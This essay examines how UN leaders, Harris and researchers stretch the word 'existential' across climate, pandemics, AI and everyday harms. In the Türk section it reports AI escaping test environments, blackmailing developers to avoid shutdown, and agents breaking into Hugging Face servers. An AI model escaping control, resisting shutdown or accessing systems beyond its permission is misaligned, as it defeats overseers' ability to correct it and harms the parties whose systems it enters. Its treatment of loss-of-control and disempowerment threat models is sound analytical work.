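US President Joe Biden told the General Assembly in September 2023 that his administration had from the beginning treated the climate crisis as an existential threat to Americans and all of humanity. In the same speech he gave a milder warning about technologies such as AI, saying they held "enormous potential and enormous peril". Guterres included climate change in his lists of existential threats in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

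For small island developing states the claim can be literal, because the sea may cover their land. Yet *Who Securitizes?* (Arias, 2022), a study of speeches in the General Assembly, found that the Security Council's five permanent members securitized climate change, or framed it as a security issue, while small island developing states did not. Securitization theory would suggest that the island states would try hardest to do this, because their survival is most at risk. Arias also found that climate discourse as a whole did not count as securitized. The study was the first quantitative test of the question, and it supports the argument about control of the agenda that Arias also used to explain why permanent members want an issue moved to the Council.

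Arias's finding is weak evidence about who uses the word "existential". Arias studied whether governments recast climate change as a security problem, and a speaker can call it existential without doing that. An island's foreign minister might tell the Assembly that the sea threatens the country's existence, then ask for deeper emission cuts and more money under the UN climate convention. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the minister has named an existential threat but has not asked anyone to go beyond normal politics. Governments can also recast climate change as a security problem while saying little about survival, as the sponsors of the Irish and Nigerien draft did in 2021. Small island states could therefore use "existential" more than any other countries at the UN, even though Arias found that they do not securitize climate change.

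The permanent members are also less united than their average result suggests. Russia vetoed the 2021 draft and China abstained, although each would have gained influence over climate policy if the Council had taken it up. The theory probably describes Britain, France and, under some presidents, the United States better than it describes Russia and China.

Scartozzi (2022), in *Climate Change in the UN Security Council*, ran an automated content analysis of the about 83,000 documents the Council published between 2001 and 2021 to map their content on climate change. He combined this with close analysis of diplomatic speeches and other primary sources. He was looking for securitization and riskification, and also for "climatization", in which security professionals begin to treat the climate as part of their job. For example, a peacekeeping mission might start planning around drought.

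Scartozzi found that although high-level talks on climate security had stalled, the Council was moving towards riskification and climatization in its daily practices, procedures and operations. Mission staff and drafters of routine documents were apparently taking account of the climate while ambassadors could not agree on whether the Council should discuss it. This counts against the view that officials must accept that a threat is existential before they change what they do.

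Arias and Scartozzi studied different UN bodies with different methods, and both found that the UN mostly does not handle climate change as an emergency. Neither set out to count uses of "existential". Their results make it likely that speakers have used the word far more often than the UN has acted on it in the way securitization theory describes, but only a count of the word in speeches could show how often they have used it.

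### Pandemics

The record for pandemics is thin, and even Liberia's foreign minister did without the word during the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

After COVID-19, Guterres wrote in *Our Common Agenda* that international institutions should prepare for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats" than the pandemic. His list began with a "high-consequence biological attack" and also included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event and a fast-moving environmental disaster. According to finm and ab, Ord had made much the same point to the UN, that institutions should begin to deal with risks more severe than COVID-19, including existential ones.

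Risk researchers would agree with most of this. Guterres placed COVID-19 below the threshold, and it killed millions of people without threatening humanity's future. The cyberattack is the exception, but he was listing extreme events in general and did not say which he thought could be existential.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is the newest of these dangers on the UN's agenda. Guterres raised it in his first General Assembly speech in 2017, and later recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned it that year. He called its potential "spectacular" and warned about its effects on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to a timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

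Six years later, according to the news report *The UN chief summons world leaders to action*, he gave the General Assembly of September 2023 a list of existential threats that ran from climate change to disruptive technologies such as AI. He used the list to support an argument about institutions. In the United Nations transcript, he criticized a Security Council and a financial system that still reflect 1945, then said, "The world has changed. Our institutions have not." He said that AI might take humanity "into more danger than we can control", but he focused on harms that had already arrived, including hate speech, disinformation and mass surveillance.

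Other governments were divided that week. Netanyahu and the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, both discussed machines that might escape human control. Malta's prime minister complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over".

In early 2025 Guterres described four ills from a "modern-day Pandora's box": runaway conflicts, rampant inequalities, the climate crisis and out-of-control technology. He told the General Assembly that, at worst, they could "upend our very existence", as reported by group.lt. He did not use "existential" in that passage, but the meaning is the same, and he included inequality more than a year before he named it among the three existential threats. Counting only uses of the adjective would therefore date inequality's inclusion too late.

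At Davos that January he described AI as an existential threat, then listed its dangers as economic disruption, loss of trust in institutions and deeper inequality. All three could be very serious, but none would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential without many further steps, which he did not describe.

The Security Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025. The official UN account, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, opens with the claim that AI's misuse or weaponization could pose an existential threat to humanity. It attributes this claim to "speakers" rather than to any particular government. Guterres told the meeting that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and again asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed the loss of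 human control among the risks. The American representative said that ideological fixations endanger progress, and included "so-called 'existential risks'" among them.

On July 1, 2026, Guterres introduced the first assessment by the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and his prepared remarks do not contain "existential". In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he praises the panel for being honest about AI's promise and clear about its harms, and tells governments that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have. UNRIC quotes the panel as warning of "catastrophic harm", whether AI does the damage by itself or people misuse it. Guterres had called AI existential before and would again within three months, so he probably chose his words here to match the occasion. The panel's forty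 members, who come from around the world, have to agree on its wording, and "catastrophic" is easier to support with evidence than "existential".

UN officials used the word again in September. UN News' *AI* (2026) reported that on the 7th the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged action before AI became an "existential risk to humanity". On the 16th Guterres gave his list of three threats and spent nearly half of his remarks on AI. UN News wrote of "runaway" AI, while the Russian state agency Sputnik, in *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), called the danger a loss of control. The two phrases mean much the same thing, and both are closer to what risk researchers mean by "existential" than the economic and social harms Guterres had listed at Davos.

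Judging by the timing, Guterres seems to have been following people in the AI industry more than leading them. The previous Saturday, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a global slowdown in developing more powerful models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported the idea, as Sputnik noted. Guterres himself said in his farewell address that AI's developers were now sounding the alarm.

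His requests were fairly ordinary. He wanted guardrails that would make AI "safe, transparent and accountable", and he said voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries took part. In his farewell address on September 22, he urged the rivals in AI to come together, as the Cold War powers once had, "to manage shared existential risks", according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). He was asking governments to negotiate, and he did not propose in these remarks the emergency powers that critics of securitization fear.

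In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied how AI is described in the United States. They chose 25 texts from government agencies, expert groups and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*, and included Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". They labelled passages with thirty codes, some from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Nobody has published a comparable study of how speakers at the UN describe AI.

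"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383, and "existential" is not among the nine leading codes reported. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, which fits Olaf Corry's idea that people who describe a risk tend to ask for precaution and rules. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times. Writers apparently discussed catastrophe and military rivals separately, sometimes in the same document.

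Government texts varied by agency. The codes "risk" (42%) and "regulation" (20%) dominated Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and a 2024 State Department statement did not treat AI as a security matter. Expert groups tended to describe a danger to all of humanity. The authors conclude that managing AI as a risk, through normal policymaking, would support more lasting cooperation than identifying it as a threat.

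That conclusion goes beyond the study's data, which cover how people talk, not how well any policy worked. Twenty-five hand-picked texts also cannot represent the whole American debate, and raw totals give a very long text like Aschenbrenner's more weight than a short statement. The study does show that the coding needed for a UN count is practical, at least on a small scale.

### Does the word survive negotiation?

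*Our Common Agenda* was Guterres's own report. Member states had asked him for it on the UN's 75th anniversary but did not negotiate its wording, so he could choose what to call existential. His most surprising choice was disinformation. He wrote that the ability to spread it on a large scale and undermine established facts "is an existential risk to humanity". finm and ab, who were delighted with most of the report, called this use "dispiritingly inappropriate" and were relieved that he did not repeat it.

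Governments negotiated the Pact for the Future, which they took up at a summit in September 2024, so its wording shows what they were prepared to accept together. An early draft, United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, opened with "a moment of acute global peril" and warned that humanity faced "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The final text, United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), replaced the first phrase with "a time of profound global transformation". It kept the word "existential" and strengthened the warning by dropping "potentially" and referring to "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make".

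That sentence does not name any danger. In the body of the Pact, governments applied the word only to a nuclear war "which could pose an existential threat to humanity". They used other language for the other dangers Guterres had raised.

| Danger | Guterres in *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Governments in the Pact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existential | Could be "an existential threat to humanity" |
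| Climate and environment | A fast-moving disaster is among the extreme risks | "One of the greatest challenges of our time" |
| Disease and biological attack | Among the extreme risks | "Emerging and evolving biological risks" |
| AI and other technology | Developments "gone awry" are among the extreme risks | "New risks for humanity", some not yet fully known |
| Disinformation | "An existential risk to humanity" | A risk to sustaining peace |

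Nuclear war is far ahead of the other dangers, much as Boyd and Wilson found in older documents. One likely reason is that the claim about nuclear war was already familiar, and governments could repeat it without changing their policies. Calling climate change existential would have had greater consequences, because developing countries could have quoted the phrase in every later argument about money. The opening sentence could keep the word because it committed nobody to anything specific.

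Even where the word "existential" stayed in the text, it did not mark the highest priority. Governments wrote that poverty "remains the greatest global challenge", a phrase they had not applied to nuclear war or any other existential risk. This ordering makes little sense to a risk researcher, but it is obvious to the many governments whose citizens are poor, and they have the votes to keep it in.

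The presiding officer told the General Assembly that the negotiated text embodied "compromise on the part of all sides", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Russia objected that governments had failed to reach the consensus they had promised, and proposed an amendment.

Negotiators weakened some of Guterres's practical proposals more than they weakened his vocabulary. In 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform, which would bring leaders together in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its cause. The Pact asks him only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within the UN's existing powers. A complex global shock is an event that severely harms a significant proportion of countries and people, across several sectors at once. The definition could cover a pandemic or a financial collapse, but it makes no special provision for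 events from which humanity might not recover.

Governments made more new commitments on AI, which they did not call existential, than on nuclear weapons, the one danger they were willing to describe that way. In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact that covers only non-military uses, they committed themselves to setting up the scientific panel that reported in 2026 and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that July. On nuclear weapons, they mostly reaffirmed obligations they already had. Nuclear disarmament would require powerful states to give up something they value, whereas a panel of scientists requires very little of them, and that probably explains the difference better than the choice of words does.

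## How the word comes to cover ordinary harms

In the Pact for the Future, governments kept "existential" almost entirely for nuclear war. Officials speaking for themselves use the word more freely, and they widen it in three ways. They can apply it when what is threatened is smaller than humanity, such as a state, democracy or one person. They can apply it to harms that damage what is threatened without ending it. They can also call something existential because it might contribute to a disaster that would also need other causes.

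Each kind of widening needs a different defence. A claim about a threat to something smaller can be literally true, as with the small business in a recession. Using the word for a lesser harm is usually exaggeration. A claim that rests on a longer chain of causes is a prediction, and its strength depends on the evidence for each link.

### Harris in London, 2023

On November 1, 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, a day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. At first, she used "existential" in a sense close to that of risk researchers. According to the White House transcript, she said that people often call AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons existential threats because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

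The danger she described fell short of that. She said the weapons could endanger "the lives of millions". Millions of deaths would be among the worst events in history but would leave almost all of humanity alive. She also did not mention AI systems escaping human control, the danger AI safety researchers most often have in mind. She was therefore already using the word for a lesser harm before she turned to everyday problems.

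Harris then turned to threats already causing harm that, "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question. A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan: "is that not existential for him?" An abusive partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs. Biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison, which Harris suggested was existential for his family. A flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, which she suggested might be existential for democracy.

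In all four examples, the referent object is smaller than humanity. Harris named it each time, so the audience could not have mistaken a cancelled health plan for a threat to the species. The size of the harm is harder to judge. The word is literally correct if the man needs dialysis and cannot pay for it, because losing the plan could kill him, but not if he finds another plan after a bad month. The imprisoned father comes closest to a definition from risk research, because Bostrom counted a lifetime in prison as a terminal outcome for one person. But Harris asked about the family, who would suffer badly but survive.

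The democracy example also depends on a long causal chain. Falsehoods have to spread, people have to stop trusting accurate reports, and enough of them then have to support or tolerate someone who ends fair elections. Courts, journalists and voters could interrupt this at several points.

Harris used the examples to argue for a broad definition of AI safety, covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals and institutions. She appealed to fairness, arguing that people whose lives AI has already damaged deserve a government's attention too. She did not argue that small harms add up to a large one, or that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms (the distraction hypothesis). The fairness argument would hold equally well with "devastating" in place of "existential", though perhaps with less effect on an audience that had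 come to discuss AI safety.

### Türk in Geneva, 2026

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used the word much more strictly when he opened a session of the Human Rights Council on September 7, 2026. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, said he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI could become "an existential risk to humanity". AI took up only a few minutes of the half-hour speech, which was mostly about wars and repression.

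His evidence was about control. He considered AI too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. According to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, he was apparently alluding to a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped supposedly controlled environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and other companies had reported similar incidents. UN News understood him to mean that AI could become so powerful that its developers could no longer control it.

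An AI system that escapes a test is far from one that ends humanity. But risk researchers worry about how the first could lead to the second, because people who cannot correct or switch off a powerful system may be unable to undo what it does.

Türk dealt with more ordinary harms separately. He called for agreed red lines, independent verification and closer cooperation on security, and then said that governments "also need to consider" AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, which he described as human rights impacts. Unlike Harris, who had called both groups of harms "existential", Türk used the word only for the danger to humanity.

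The word's meaning widened when Turk's office explained his speech. Farge noted in the Reuters report *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that Turk had not elaborated on the nature of the risks. A spokeswoman told Reuters that failures involving powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She also cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. The report's opening sentence put a threat to humanity next to "disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems", so a hurried reader could conclude that the UN now considers such disruptions existential too.

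It isn't clear which kind of widening the spokeswoman had in mind. Countries recover from blackouts, and some have recovered democracy after losing it. If she meant that such disruption is existential in itself, she was applying the word to a lesser harm. If she meant that it could lead to something from which humanity would not recover, she didn't explain how. She may have just been giving a reporter the most concrete examples she had.

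### Comparing the uses

Two statements made at the UN in 2021, Guterres's on disinformation and the Estonian delegate's on climate change, make useful comparisons.

| Statement | Smaller referent object? | Lesser harm? | Longer causal chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris: AI-enabled weapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity" | No | Yes, if they kill "millions" | No |
| Harris: a lost health plan is "existential for him" | Yes, one person | Yes, unless he dies for lack of care | Only if he does |
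| Harris: a wrongful imprisonment is "existential for his family" | Yes, one family | Yes | No |
| Harris: disinformation is "existential for democracy" | Yes, a system of government | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Guterres: disinformation is "an existential risk to humanity" | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Türk: advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" | No | No | Slightly |
| Türk's spokeswoman: AI failures could disrupt infrastructure and democratic institutions | No | Yes, if she meant the disruption itself | Yes, if she meant what might follow |
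| Estonia's delegate: climate change threatens the existence of some island states | Yes, a state | No | No |

After humanity as a whole, island states have the strongest case for calling a threat existential. A country that loses all its territory to the sea has lost what security policy is supposed to protect, so their use of the word fits its security sense exactly. It is a wider use only when compared with the word's meaning in risk research.

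Harris and Guterres both warned about disinformation, but Harris's claim is much easier to defend, because elections work badly when voters cannot find out what their government has done. Guterres phrased his claim like a warning about nuclear war, but he did not show how that harm to elections could lead to the end of humanity's prospects.

Calling an indirect harm "an existential risk to humanity" makes it harder to rank dangers than Harris's health plan example does. Listeners can tell from "existential for him" that the harm is to one person. But they can't tell from "an existential risk to humanity" how many steps separate the harm from the catastrophe, and those who trust the speaker will probably assume there are few.

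### How small harms could add up

Some researchers have tried to supply those steps. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent AI causes it abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions from AI wear down society's ability to cope, until an event it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She keeps the outcome as severe as in Ord's definition and changes only how it comes about.

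Her reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a faulty trading program, and spreads to connected systems, whose reactions amplify it. Past a threshold, the whole changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they are told, governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

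Both of the spokeswoman's examples fit this scenario. Infrastructure failure is the trigger, and damage to democratic institutions is one reason recovery fails. This is the most charitable reading of her remark.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, which the definition also requires. COVID-19 is also a weak example because most economies recovered from it. She describes irreversible collapse as a real possibility in the scenario without showing what would prevent survivors from rebuilding. She accepts that the hypothesis needs testing with simulations and that researchers do not yet know how to tell when a threshold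 is near.

A smaller dispute is about definitions. She quotes Ord as treating an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excluding combinations of events that are bad in total. Taken literally, this would rule out many slow declines. But if humanity's potential is permanently lost, the speed of the loss doesn't seem to matter.

Three legal scholars took a similar approach using ideas from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but think researchers have looked at too few ways of reaching it. They express the risk as a product:

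Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in society, and the exposure is the point where they meet. In an earthquake, the hazard is the tremor, the vulnerability is a building that cannot withstand it, and the exposure is the building's location in an earthquake zone. Risk is the product of the three, so halving a vulnerability reduces it as much as halving the hazard, and a vulnerability that never meets a hazard adds no risk. A government can therefore reduce existential risk without knowing which disaster is coming, for instance by making its food supply depend less on a few staple crops.

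Liu and colleagues also show how easily the adjective spreads. They call these weaknesses "existential vulnerabilities", and their examples include biological ageing, globalised diets and greeting customs that bring people into close contact. Handshakes help diseases spread, but nobody would call a handshake an existential threat. Their discussion of AI could be misread in the same way, because a politician could easily borrow the phrase "meta-level existential threat" and leave out the condition attached to it. They write that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda could amount to such a threat if these trends led to rushed, counterproductive regulation or badly damaged governments' ability to cooperate against other dangers.

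### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a blackout, a war or an AI plotting to take over. Its argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

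AI could remove that dependence step by step:

1. AI systems do more and more work better and more cheaply than people can.
2. Companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose out to companies that don't.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people's influence as consumers shrinks with them.
4. Governments come to live mainly on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to care what citizens want.
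5. Companies that have grown rich from AI use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

The result could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, on investments or government payments, but no longer have much say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think even the comfortable version would be an enormous loss of human potential, in Ord's sense. Many people would hesitate to put a rich but powerless humanity in the same category as an extinct one, and Cremer and Kemp made much the same objection to the standard definitions.

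*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* to a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The last step is the weakest, because people without wages can still afford what they need if someone replaces the income. The paper accordingly focuses much of its risk management on that step, by making sure that people's needs are met.

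Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state that no longer needs its citizens may stop paying them. Pensioners today receive benefits without working, but they vote in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire. Much of the argument depends on whether voters could protect their incomes once hardly anyone's work was needed, and nobody knows whether they could.

### What could interrupt the decline

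In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of both accounts. His main complaint is that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would watch the decline without responding. He wants anyone who writes such a scenario to specify social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions react to a technology and change its course.

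One of these mechanisms is collective resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently demanded rules on the use of AI. Another is the difference between political systems. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control of the economy and public debate, so AI is unlikely to have the same effects everywhere. People could also react in opposite ways, with some growing attached to AI companions and others rebelling against systems that limit their freedom.

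The point about political systems weakens the argument most. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is both global and permanent, but a few large countries could prevent it from being either by taking a different path. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that those countries would fall behind, but that claim about competition between states needs its own evidence.

Jedlička overstates the rest of the case. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist but argue that competitors will displace them. So the disagreement is about whether resistance would work, and the history is not very encouraging. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived.

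Resistance could also make a catastrophe more likely. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that conflicts within or between countries might turn violent. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends in war. Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, worldwide decline less plausible but does not show that the total risk is low. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have often done so in the past.

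### Being existential and raising existential risk

Even if the accumulative hypothesis is correct, the individual harms in the chain are not existential. Kasirzadeh writes that "no single AI application poses an immediate existential threat" and that not every social risk has existential implications. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. A car journey adds to global warming, but it would be odd to call the journey an existential threat.

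Calling a harm "existential" means that humanity's future is lost if the harm happens, while saying that it "raises existential risk" means only that it makes such a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10% if public debate stays healthy and 11% if disinformation ruins it. Disinformation would then be a very serious problem, since an extra percentage point is an enormous amount of risk for all of humanity. But even with public debate ruined, there would be an 89% chance of no catastrophe, and 10 of the 11 percentage points of risk would exist without disinformation.

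The line between the two claims is not perfectly sharp. A large nuclear war might leave survivors who rebuild, so it too only raises the chance of a permanent loss. But less else would have to go wrong for that loss to follow a nuclear war than for it to follow disinformation.

The claim that a harm raises existential risk is usually the better one for policy, because researchers can try to estimate how much it does so and compare it with other dangers. A contributing cause may even deserve more money than a direct one if it is cheaper to reduce. But anyone who makes this claim needs to describe how the harm would raise the risk and give some idea of how likely that is. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues give a numerical estimate for the route they describe, so for now they have shown that ordinary harms could contribute to existential risk, but not how much.

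None of this supports Harris's example of the health plan. She called losing the plan existential for one man, but his loss makes no noticeable difference to humanity's prospects. Millions of such decisions might make a difference if they destroyed trust in institutions, but she did not make that argument. Türk's spokeswoman would have been easier to defend if she had said that AI failures could raise existential risk by weakening the systems that recovery depends on.

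The distinction also affects what governments should build. For the decisive route, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a wider crisis. An official who calls both dangers existential without saying which route is meant leaves it unclear which of these responses is needed.

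### Is this concept creep?

Psychologists have studied a similar drift in other words. In 2016 Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of words about harm. A word can creep horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour or experience, or vertically, to milder ones (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021, *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*). In the 1970s "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread horizontally to offices, the internet and the shunning of colleagues, and vertically to acts that are unintended or happen only once.

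Researchers have looked for this pattern in about 800,000 summaries of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became relatively more common, and some of the words examined took on broader meanings. The evidence for vertical creep, in which a word comes to cover milder cases, is weaker. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma.

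Striking examples of "existential" are easy to collect, but they do not prove that speakers in general now use the word more loosely. Psychiatric diagnosis is a useful comparison. Critics had long complained that successive editions of the American diagnostic manual were turning ordinary life into illness. But according to Haslam and colleagues, a review of studies that diagnosed the same people under different editions found no general loosening of the criteria, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded.

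The parallel holds for two of the three kinds of widening. Applying "existential" to a lesser harm is vertical creep, and choosing a smaller referent object is roughly horizontal creep, because the word reaches new kinds of victim. Lengthening the causal chain has no clear counterpart in Haslam's theory, which is about what people count as harm and includes little about what leads to it.

The history of "existential" also differs from that of "bullying", which began with a narrow meaning and spread outwards. The strict sense of "existential" came late, so a diplomat who applies the word to a sinking island is continuing an older usage. Concept creep better describes the debate about AI, where researchers had established the strict sense and Harris deliberately stretched it. Haslam's proposed cause, a growing sensitivity to suffering and injustice, also fits her speech, but it does not fit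 Mark Zuckerberg's use of the word for a plan to break up Facebook.

Haslam and colleagues expect concept creep to have both good and bad effects, since broader words can draw attention to neglected suffering but can also trivialize severe harm. In one study, people with broader ideas of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that a woman who had faced sexism at work deserved compensation. In another, people with broader ideas of mental illness viewed seeking help more favourably. These studies compared individuals at one time, so they cannot show what happens to a society when a word's meaning broadens. They also concern harms that one person can suffer, and it's unclear whether the findings apply to a word about survival.

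The philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that broader words confuse people. She argues that speakers can always add a qualification, and that Spanish speakers can tell fingers from toes although they use *dedos* for both. Harris's "for him" is one such qualification. Türk's spokeswoman added none, which suggests that qualifications prevent confusion only when speakers use them.

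On Kitsik's account, people are really arguing about which problems get attention, including money and time. A strong word can provoke an emotional reaction, and it can invoke a commitment that an institution has already made. A university that has promised to act against sexual harassment comes under pressure to deal with any behaviour that people start to call sexual harassment, whether or not its head feels strongly about it.

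The theory is weakest on commitment when applied to "existential", because few institutions have promised to act on whatever the word covers. In the Pact for the Future, governments at the UN attached no specific new duty to it. "AI safety" was more useful to Harris in this respect. On the day she argued for defining it more broadly, she also announced a US AI Safety Institute, whose work could have expanded along with the term. Türk could already use "human rights" in this way for jobs, democracy and the environment, because governments have signed treaties that oblige them to protect those rights.

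## Whether a wider word takes attention and money from the worst risks

Governments have limited attention and money, so critics of the wider use of "existential" worry about dilution, meaning that the worst risks would lose priority.

### The dilution argument

Steve Saideman, a professor of international affairs at Carleton University, complained in 2015 that politicians and pundits often stretch "existential threat" "to the point of meaninglessness". He graded threats as minor, severe or existential. He thought Russia was an existential threat to the United States and Canada because it had enough nuclear weapons to destroy North America and was making nuclear threats against American allies. He did not consider France a threat to the United States, although it could also destroy the country. He thought cyberattacks, Iran and climate change were serious and needed attention, but that calling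 them existential for the United States or Canada was fear-mongering.

Duke University's *Are we overusing “crisis,” “emergency,” and “national security threat”?* (2018) makes a similar complaint about other words. If officials call everything a crisis, they can lose sight of which security tasks should come first.

The full argument has four steps:

1. The word "existential" separates the worst risks from the rest.
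2. Officials use the word to decide where attention and money go.
3. As speakers apply it to more dangers, officials learn less from hearing it.
4. Officials who still rely on it spread their effort more thinly, and the worst risks lose priority.

The Duke essay adds that a label can affect who does the work. People expect the armed forces to deal with a "national security threat", so using that phrase for poor schools or inadequate health care could pull soldiers away from preparing for war even if no budget shrank. This problem is smaller for "existential", which doesn't imply that any particular department should respond.

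### An invented example

Suppose a government calls five risks existential, and four of them really could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It splits 100 units of money equally among the five, so each gets 20. People then start calling 15 lesser dangers existential too, and the government splits the same 100 units among all 20.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with the label | 5 | 20 |
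| Truly existential risks among them | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a labelled risk is truly existential | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Money for each risk | 20 | 5 |
| Money for the four worst risks together | 80 | 20 |

To give each of the worst risks 20 units again, the government would have to spend 20 × 20 = 400 units, four times its original budget. With equal shares, the budget always has to grow in proportion to the list to keep each share the same. A government that tripled its budget to 300 units could truthfully say it was spending far more on "existential" risks, while each of the worst four got 15 units instead of 20.

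Officials could still use the word as a first filter and then look more closely at the dangers it covers. If the government watches 100 dangers, one picked at random has a 4% chance of being truly existential, compared with 20% for one picked from the long list.

The result depends above all on the assumption that officials divide the money equally. If they already know which four risks are worst, they could keep spending 80 units on those four, which would then lose nothing, and divide the other 20 units among the remaining 16, at 1.25 each. Real governments are probably somewhere in between. If officials split half the money equally among all the labelled risks and gave the other half to the worst four, each of those four would get 22.5 units under the short list and 15 under the long one. They would lose a third of their money, compared with three quarters under equal shares, and the budget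 would have to grow by only half to make up the loss.

The example also assumes that the 15 added risks come with no funding of their own, although a danger such as climate change usually already has ministries and budgets. And it assumes that all 15 are lesser dangers. If the short list had left out some truly existential risks, lengthening it might be the only way to get them any money.

### Whether the word loses its force

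Psychologists have tested whether people take a word less seriously once it covers milder cases, though not with "existential". *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through examples that were severe and typical, marginal, or a mixture of the two. The results of every experiment supported the prediction that people who learned about marginal examples would see the harm as less serious than people who learned about severe ones.

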